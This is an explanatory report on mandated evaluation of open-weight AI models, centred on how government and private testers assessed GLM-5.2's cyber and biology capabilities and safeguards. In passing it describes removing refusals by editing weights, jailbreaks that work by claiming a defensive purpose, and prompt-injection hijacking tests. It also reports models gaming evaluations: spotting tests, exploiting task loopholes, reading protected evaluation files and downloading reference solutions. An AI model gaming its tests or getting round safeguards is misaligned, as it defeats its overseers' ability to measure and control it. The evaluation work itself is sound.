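# Government AI institutes or accredited private laboratories as mandated evaluators of open-weight models

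## What evaluating an open-weight model involves

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, usually called weights, are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers of open-weight models put the weights on a public platform such as Hugging Face. If a model is closed, its developer keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through a website or an application programming interface (API) that the developer controls. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code, which is why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-weight" rather than the looser "open source". The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned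 with AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

Developers have so far largely decided for themselves how to test a model before they publish it. If a law required outside testing, the tester could be a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), or a private laboratory approved by a public authority. Both kinds of tester have already examined one open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Which kind is more suitable depends on what the testing involves, and testing an open-weight model differs from testing a closed one.

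### What changes once the weights are public

A developer cannot recall published weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because existing copies would keep working even if it stopped distributing the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month.

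The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) notes that monitoring, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and bans on abusive users all require control over access. A developer can supply a classifier with the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch it off.

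Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is more durable in one respect, because it is stored in the weights and copied with them. But a user who has the weights can undo it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough effort will defeat any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make them burdensome to remove. They report that thousands of open-weight text models already circulate in versions altered to remove their safeguards.

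How much the removal of safeguards matters depends on who would do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take substantial computing power to run and modify, which mostly limits the risk to well-resourced groups. But they also point out that one capable team can strip a model of its safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. Those users would still face the cost of running a very large model, but they would no longer need the skill to modify it.

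An open-weight model can keep changing after an evaluator has tested it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a preprint on graded access to AI, describes a model A that has passed its evaluation and a series of derivatives, A₁ to Aₙ, that users make from it. Some of the derivatives would have failed, and no mechanism exists to evaluate them before people use them. Closed models can have a similar problem, because some developers sell customers the ability to train a model further through an API, and customers have overridden safeguards that way. With a closed model, though, the provider can detect the attempt and withdraw access.

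Openness also helps evaluators. A letter on open-weight models that Microsoft (2026) published argues that safety may depend on letting more people test and strengthen the models society relies on, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that regulators, academics and civil society groups can all examine public weights with the same tools an attacker would use. The argument is sound but limited, because most of this scrutiny begins after publication, when a bad finding can no longer keep the model out of circulation. Such a finding can still inform the next release or prompt a platform to take down a dangerous derivative.

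Pre-release evaluation, in which someone other than the developer tests the model before the weights go public, is therefore the last point at which a finding can change the decision to publish. The developer can also choose a degree of openness between closed and fully public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) sets out tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the context. According to the framework it co-wrote, Z.ai took a similar approach with GLM-5.3: vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access and an API followed, and Z.ai published the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

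### Capability, safeguards, and capability without safeguards

An evaluator can test what a model is able to do by giving it tasks, such as questions about laboratory biology or exercises in breaking into a simulated computer network, and comparing its scores with those of human experts or other models. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tasks, which makes the scores less reliable than they look.

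Testers also measure how well the safeguards hold by sending the model harmful requests, some plain and some disguised, and counting how often it complies. Developers of open-weight models have tended to report this kind of result. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) find these results useful but see a key flaw in them, which is that they describe the model as released, while a determined attacker will modify it.

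To find out what the model can do once its safeguards are gone, testers work on a copy that no longer refuses requests, and may also train it further in the dangerous subject, since an attacker could do the same.

Testing refusals alone can rank open-weight models wrongly, because refusals don't stop anyone willing to remove them once the weights are published. A hypothetical model that is highly capable in biology and refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests may well be safer behind a monitored API than one that refuses only 60 per cent but knows little that would help anyone. Once both are published, the first is more dangerous, because its knowledge of biology remains after its refusals are removed. Tse and colleagues therefore want evaluators to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from an open-weight model. They also recommend that developers estimate in advance the "safety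 gap", the difference in dangerous capability between the intact model and one stripped of its safeguards, and they cite evidence that this gap widens as models grow. If so, a reassuring result on a small model is weak evidence about a larger one of the same design.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is an example of such a test. Before release, its researchers deliberately trained the model towards misuse in biology and cyber operations, then compared the result with other open and closed models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add marginally to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with reported pre-release tests of this type.

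The comparison with existing models measures marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what people can already obtain. It guards against alarm over a model that can do no more than those already available. But Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases can each add a small, acceptable risk and together add a large one.

A tester also cannot establish the true worst case. An experiment on a modified model shows what one team achieved with its budget and methods, and a better team might get further. Casper and colleagues note that attacks vary in so many ways that testing them all would take too much compute, and that safeguards which survive one form of tampering can fail against another. An evaluator therefore has to choose which kind of attacker to imitate. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine,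 professional engineering teams, and actors whose resources match those of the developer. Imitating the last group costs far more than imitating the first.

All of this requires access to the weights. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute explains that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot assess the risks of modification, and that full access lets them estimate worst-case harm more rigorously. Before publication, only the developer can give that access.

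### The RAND review of current practice

On 4 May 2026, RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review of how far existing evaluations meet these demands. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) observe that most evaluation practices were developed around closed models and fail to account for the risk factors that open release introduces. As a remedy, they propose "proportional evaluation", whose practices they number PE1 to PE4. They reviewed how developers and others had evaluated open-weight models released from the start of 2025 through April 2026, and judged each model family by which of these practices its evaluations fulfilled.

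Of 37 families, one fulfilled all of PE1 to PE4. Most (at least 19) fulfilled none, so at most 17 fulfilled some but not all.

The figures measure evaluation practice, not danger. A model family that scored zero may be harmless, and a weak model may hardly justify expensive tests. But the figures do show that evaluation suited to open release was rare when testing was left largely to developers. Casper and colleagues' remark about gpt-oss supports this, though the two works are not fully independent evidence because Casper is an author of both.

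Tse and colleagues, in a list separate from RAND's, say pre-release analysis should include simulated tampering, audits with full access to the weights, tests of how long safeguards last under attack, and comparison with models already available. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the form of release changes materially.

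### Voluntary testing, mandated testing and approved testers

In a voluntary scheme, developers can decline to take part and the government can leave out any models it likes. Little is public about the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of AI models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, both the Chinese ones that many American companies use and those from American developers such as Meta.

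A law can require testing without requiring an outsider to do it. Since August 2025, as RAND's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* explains, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their systemic risks. The provider must ensure that the evaluation happens, but may do it in house. (The "proportionality" in that title is the EU legal principle that a regulator must fit its actions to their aims, not the proportional evaluation of Paskov and colleagues.) The term "mandated evaluator" is more specific and means the body that a law requires or empowers to test a model.

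If that body is private, a public authority has to approve it, and statutes use several terms for this approval, not always consistently. Registration places an evaluator on an official list, often after only formal checks. Accreditation, in the strict sense, means that an accrediting body has examined the evaluator's staff and methods against a published standard and attested to its competence. A licence permits work that would otherwise be unlawful, and the authority can revoke it. Designation assigns a named body a particular task under a statute, so that its findings have legal effect. A laboratory can therefore be accredited but have no legal role until an authority designates it.

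The phrase "accredited evaluator" is also used more broadly for any private body that a public authority has licensed, designated or otherwise approved to test AI models. American laws and bills call such a body an independent verification organisation, or IVO.

### Four criteria for judging an evaluator

Technical depth, legal authority, independence and capacity are separate qualities, and an evaluator can be strong in one but lack another. No single body needs all four, because different bodies can carry out different steps of an audit.

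Technical depth is how thoroughly an evaluator can find out what a model can be made to do, including after modification. METR, an American non-profit that specialises in testing AI models, had the expertise to criticise OpenAI's plans for the gpt-oss tests in detail. For example, it asked for further robustness checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test that seemed especially important to whether the model would count as "High" capability under OpenAI's rules. METR had no legal authority to enforce its 17 recommendations, so OpenAI chose which to follow (METR, 2025). OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partially addressed all six of the most urgent.

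Legal authority is the power to obtain a model, require its testing and act on the result. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, has statutory authority. But the Act places the duty to evaluate on providers, so the Office can receive a provider's report without having tested the model itself. Legal authority also doesn't give an evaluator technical expertise. For open-weight models, the power to obtain the weights matters mainly before release, because afterwards any evaluator can download them. Once copies have spread, an order to the developer achieves little, and regulators have to act mainly through the platforms that host the models and the companies that deploy them.

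Independence means freedom from control by the developer, by whoever pays and by politicians with a stake in the finding. RAND's *Canary*, a joint project with METR to evaluate frontier models before release, gets its main funding from The Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative housed at TED, so it does not have to rely on fees from the companies it examines. But the grant gives it no legal authority, and it needs a developer's cooperation to access an unreleased model.

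Capacity means having enough qualified people, computing power and time to test the required number of models. OpenAI had this capacity for gpt-oss and could train and test modified versions of the model before the release date. But OpenAI was not independent, because it wanted to publish the model and also decided whether the results allowed it to.

Capacity may be the hardest of the four for an outside evaluator to secure. Public platforms hold far more models than anyone could run tampering tests on, and Casper and colleagues list evaluation at that scale among the field's unsolved problems. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive evaluation and third-party audits for releases that surpass the best closed models, standard protocols for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below. Even so, the workload could be heavy. RAND's review alone covered 37 model families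 released over sixteen months, or more than two a month.

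## GLM-5.2 as tested by two governments and by private evaluators

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 under the permissive MIT licence. *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), an early test by the software-security company Semgrep, puts the model at roughly 750 billion parameters. Z.ai reported scores in coding, science and mathematics but none for cyber operations or safeguards. It also published no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Most public knowledge of the model's risks therefore comes from outsiders.

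Two government bodies and at least four private organisations tested GLM-5.2. They all had access to the same published weights, so their tests allow a fairly direct comparison of their technical depth.

### How CAISI set up its tests

The most detailed public report is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI completed the assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it on 17 July.

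CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of querying Z.ai's API. A company that hosts a model can add filters or change the model's settings, so a test through an API partly measures the company's service. Testing downloaded weights shows how the model behaves for someone who runs it privately. CAISI warns that results through an API may differ, particularly for safeguards.

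Hosting the model also meant that CAISI had to configure it correctly. It ran a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. Compression or a wrong setting can make a model less capable, so CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics competition AIME 2026, and reproduced Z.ai's results. A faulty copy is therefore unlikely to explain lower scores elsewhere, although both tests require short answers and could miss a fault that appears only in long tasks. Scores also depended on the prompt. CAISI used one supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

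The assessment compares GLM-5.2 with closed American models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of these three with their system-level filters off but their trained refusals still in place. With the filters on, blocked answers would have counted as failed tasks and made the closed models look weaker than they are.

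### Capability scores and the combined estimate

The table gives CAISI's main results outside mathematics, as percentages with standard errors. DeepSeek V4 Pro is another Chinese open-weight model.

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | Yes | 21.4 ± 0.9 | n/a | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
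| CTF-Archive (cyber) | Yes | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (software) | No | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
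| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which covers 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen flags record how far it gets, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice, and the score is the share of available flags it captures. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text.

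The gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview is too large to be sampling noise. It is 35.8 points on ExploitBench, about 25 times the combined standard error, and 26.3 points on CTF-Archive, about 6.5 times. The standard errors don't account for the choice of tools or budget. CAISI allowed each model 300 messages per ExploitBench task, and a higher limit might have changed the scores.

The science questions separate the models much less clearly. On GPQA-Diamond, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 score half a point apart, each with a standard error of two points, and both are close to the maximum.

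PortBench is more informative because CAISI wrote it and has not published it, so a developer is unlikely to have trained on its questions. The model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench, compared with about 12 on the public SWE-Bench Verified. Prior exposure to the public questions could explain the difference, but PortBench may just be harder.

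To combine results into one estimate, CAISI borrows item response theory from the design of school examinations. The method gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the probability of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed scores. On its charts, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 91 per cent. The overall estimate draws on 15 benchmarks and 35 models, with a separate fit for cyber tasks. Because the tasks share one scale, CAISI can compare models that took somewhat different tests. The DeepSeek figure for CTF-Archive, for example, is an estimate from a subset of the questions.

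On this measure, GLM-5.2 was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in cyber capability to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. But a single ability figure rests on the assumption that a stronger model is more likely to succeed at every task, so it can't show that a model is good at short problems and poor at long ones, as GLM-5.2 turned out to be.

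### Four months behind, or seven

To measure how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones, AISI matched each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

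The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and web exploitation. AISI rates 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older, at all four difficulty levels.

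The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

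A private test points towards the second explanation. Irregular, an AI security company, hosted the weights itself and ran three sets of tests, which it reported in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). Among the short technical tasks, GLM-5.2 solved three that required several exploitation steps and a change of approach after a first failure. It solved none of the open-ended research problems on real targets and none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in Irregular's own CyScenarioBench, although in those scenarios it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in. Irregular judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall cyber capability to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less reliable, and said it was weakest at long chains of dependent steps.

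CAISI, AISI and Irregular all compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and found the two close on at least some cyber tasks. Their results are not fully independent, because CAISI ran its agent tests in Inspect, a testing framework that AISI develops, but the tasks differed enough for their agreement to be meaningful evidence. A private company, working alone, also found the weakness on long attacks that AISI found.

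GLM-5.2 had roughly reached the closed frontier of February 2026, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances. For GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, NIST again estimated a gap of around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

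Price also matters to an attacker, who can run a cheap model more often. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full run on a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

### Semgrep, Graphistry and SaferAI

The earliest private results were much narrower. Semgrep published its test on 22 June, six days after the weights came out. Semgrep asked models to find one type of flaw, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR), in real open-source applications. An application has this flaw if a user can change an identifier in a request, such as a customer number, and receive someone else's data.

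Semgrep scored the models by F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall R (the share of real flaws that the model finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A model that reports ten flaws, of which seven are real, in code that contains fourteen has a precision of 70 per cent, a recall of 50 per cent and an F1 of about 58 per cent. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 37 per cent with Opus 4.6 and 28 per cent in an entry labelled "Opus 4.8/4.7". (Semgrep's text gives Claude Code 32 per cent, a figure that matches neither entry but is close to their average.)

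Semgrep's test does not show that GLM-5.2 was the better model, because the open-weight models ran in a simple harness, the software that feeds a model its material and carries out its actions, while Claude ran in a different one. Semgrep's own commercial harness, which locates the relevant parts of an application before the model starts, raised Opus 4.8 to 53 per cent. GPT-5.5 reached 61 per cent in that harness and 20 per cent outside it, though the published table marks the setup for the lower score as assumed rather than known. The harness could therefore matter more than the model. Semgrep cautions that this was one task, one dataset and one run, and it gives no error margins. In its later test, reported in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, closed models led, and an unexplained variation in GLM-5.3's results was still under investigation.

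Another disadvantage of testing on public code is that a model may remember it. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that when Irregular later asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, recalled code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same. The figure comes from a different model and test, but recall could also have contributed to results on Semgrep's dataset and, in principle, on CAISI's two public cyber benchmarks. According to Semgrep, Z.ai had also disclosed that during training GLM-5.2 read protected evaluation files and downloaded reference solutions more than its predecessor had. CAISI's description of its methods mentions no check for such behaviour.

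Graphistry, a company that makes tools for investigating security data, tested GLM-5.2 on CyBT-CTF, a set of investigation problems. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026), the model solved 28 of 59, the best result for an open-weight model, while Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own Louie.ai harness. With 59 problems, each solve rate has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the difference could be partly luck. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Investigating an attack is different from carrying one out, and eWeek rightly treats the Semgrep and Graphistry results as evidence that GLM-5.2 can assist security analysis, not that it matches Mythos at building attacks.

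The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks. It estimated that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields, and reported that the model refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. The Next Web, citing a TechCrunch report, doesn't name the benchmarks or give the number of tasks, so SaferAI's estimate of the gap is hard to check against those of CAISI and AISI.

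### Why CAISI saw refusals and SaferAI did not

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, which seems to contradict SaferAI's findings. The most likely explanation is that the two evaluators asked the model for different things.

CAISI tested refusals with 30 single requests on matters such as sabotage, malicious payloads and ways around common defences. Each request clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because much security work is legitimate and a model can't otherwise be expected to refuse it. GLM-5.2 complied with few of them. CAISI also tried 30 published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and kept the most effective one for each model. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 complied with few requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

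CAISI then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages it would complete before refusing, up to a limit of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused. These tasks involve building working attacks, but they include no stated criminal purpose, and a security researcher might do the same work. SaferAI's offensive tasks were probably closer to these than to the 30 openly malicious requests. AISI also found that safeguards did little to impede its cyber tests of recent open-weight models.

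GLM-5.2's refusals therefore seem to depend on the user's stated purpose, which an attacker can change. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a security consultant describes Russian-language forums where hackers discussed how easily they could jailbreak the model. Some only had to claim that they wanted to protect their own company from attack. A mandated evaluator that ran only the 30 requests would have reported fairly strong safeguards, even though the model would help build an exploit from beginning to end.

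In biology the two results are closer. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models in CAISI's comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. The test measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure even if it helped nobody.

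GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model reads while working for someone else. CAISI tried 31 public attacks across four malicious tasks, and none succeeded. It chose the best attack on one set of cases and measured it on another. When an automated system devised attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one route of attack. Resistance to hijacking protects the model's user from outsiders but does not stop users from misusing the model themselves.

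### No test of the model with its safeguards removed

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards only on the model as Z.ai released it, and only against misuse through prompts. It notes that attackers could also use methods such as "abliteration", which edits the weights to suppress refusals, so it calls its results a lower bound.

Removing the refusals would probably have changed little for exploit development, because the model complied anyway. It could matter more in biology, where the model refused some questions. Further training on a dangerous subject might also have raised the model's capability. OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss before release, but none of these evaluators reported doing it with GLM-5.2. AISI says it did not pursue specific elicitation, meaning extra work to draw out a model's best performance, and that its results are probably slight underestimates.

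Neither government published an estimate of how much GLM-5.2 could help a biological attacker once its safeguards were removed, even though every evaluator could download and modify the weights. Time and computing power may explain part of this omission. CAISI needed some of Nvidia's most powerful chips just to run GLM-5.2, and training a model of this size takes far more computing power.

### Access to closed models and to unreleased weights

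CAISI's clearest advantage over the private testers was its access to closed models. SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because it refused too consistently. CAISI could test Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their outer filters, and could include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted. An evaluator needs this comparison to judge marginal risk. With only public access, it cannot tell how far an open-weight model is from the best closed ones, even if it studies the open-weight model closely.

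This advantage depends on permission from closed-model developers, who could give the same permission to an accredited private evaluator. Even with it, not every government test was deeper than every private one. Irregular hosted the weights and had its own set of multi-stage attack scenarios. CAISI's unpublished tests covered software engineering, hijacking and safeguards, but both of its current cyber capability benchmarks were public. CAISI added breadth by testing several subjects under documented settings and with error margins, whereas Semgrep based its ranking on a single run.

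Neither the governments nor the private evaluators reported having the weights before release, so their results came too late to delay publication. The staged release of GLM-5.3, however, delayed the weights by two weeks, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. The findings on GLM-5.2 also soon became outdated, as AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

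Semgrep was quick partly because it tested so little. CAISI completed its broader assessment on 8 July, and the results became public 31 days after the weights did. Before CAISI finished, Axios had reported the forum discussions about jailbreaking the model.

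## The UK AI Security Institute

AISI could test GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission because Z.ai had already published the weights. AISI needs the developer's consent to test a model before release. No British law requires a developer to hand over a model or allows AISI to delay or stop a release.

### Legal status and ties to ministers

The government founded AISI in 2023 without an Act of Parliament. The institute is part of a government department and has no legal powers of its own. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the government broke up that department in July 2026. AISI then moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the public sector's adoption of AI, according to the British Society for Immunology. The web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still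 describes AISI as a research organisation within DSIT.

Because no statute fixes AISI's purpose, ministers can change it by announcement. In a speech in Munich in February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would also gain a team on criminal misuse and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

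AISI is publicly funded, so it does not need fees from the companies whose models it tests, but it is close to ministers. In August 2025 the Prime Minister appointed AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as his AI adviser. She was to divide her time between the two jobs and report directly to him and the Technology Secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). The Cabinet Office also shares responsibility for the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, as Raconteur reports. If one of those companies wanted to publish a powerful open-weight model, the department that housed AISI would have a stake in the result.

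The government also has ties to foreign developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving a new national biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade body techUK. AISI has still published findings that developers would not welcome, including an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5. This is some evidence that AISI is independent of developers, but it does not show how AISI would treat a company in which the government had invested.

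### Access by agreement

AISI's access to unreleased models began with promises that developers made at the UK's AI summit in November 2023. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a Commons committee found in 2024 that, despite these promises, the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to name the companies that had refused.

AISI's access later improved. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations given access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release. The minister attributed this to AISI's good reputation among developers (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

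Despite that reputation, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September, and the White House asked both Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1, but added that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the most capable models.

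Testing had resumed by 12 October and included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. AISI had no means of forcing this. If a developer refuses, the institute can tell ministers and Parliament, keep negotiating, or wait for the release. Waiting did not help with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to certain American organisations. If the model is open-weight, AISI can get the weights when they are released to everyone.

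### Money, computing power and staff

At the start of 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and funding of about £66 million a year. The government added £120 million in the October Budget, according to Professional Security Magazine's *Budget comments* (2026), but the annual increase depends on how many years that sum covers. A month later, Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the American centre's funding at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's. That implies roughly $80 million, or £60 million, a year for AISI, so the comparison probably leaves out the new money.

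The Budget also gave £40 million to a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. AISI may have to compete with the new unit for specialists.

AISI has relied partly on priority access to the AI Research Resource, the government's programme of public supercomputers, for its computing power. This spares it the cost of building a large data centre. Its ability to retrain a very large open-weight model, rather than only run one, depends on how many chips it can use at once and for how long, which cannot be inferred from priority access alone.

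AISI competes for staff with the companies it tests. In 2025 it advertised senior technical roles at up to about £145,000, including an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. That is high for the civil service but well below what leading AI companies can pay, so AISI also relies on public service and early access to new models to attract staff. If developers withdrew that access, AISI could also lose staff.

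### Testing methods and open-weight safeguards

AISI uses several methods, because a model that answers written questions well may still fail at practical work. Its staff test models with biology and chemistry questions, software tasks, and the graded cyber exercises and simulated networks they used on GLM-5.2. They also study whether a model helps untrained people succeed at laboratory work. Specialist attackers, known as red-teamers, try to get round the models' safeguards.

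AISI published results from two years of this testing in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which DSIT summarised in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. The time red-teamers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still eventually found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

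Those extra hours help the developer of a closed model, who can spot and ban the attacker, but they hardly matter for an open-weight model, because its user can edit the weights to remove its refusals.

AISI researchers have also worked on safeguards meant to survive such editing. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from AISI, the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and elsewhere, tried to prevent models from learning dangerous biology by filtering texts on dual-use biology out of the training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, then attacked them by training them on the missing subject.

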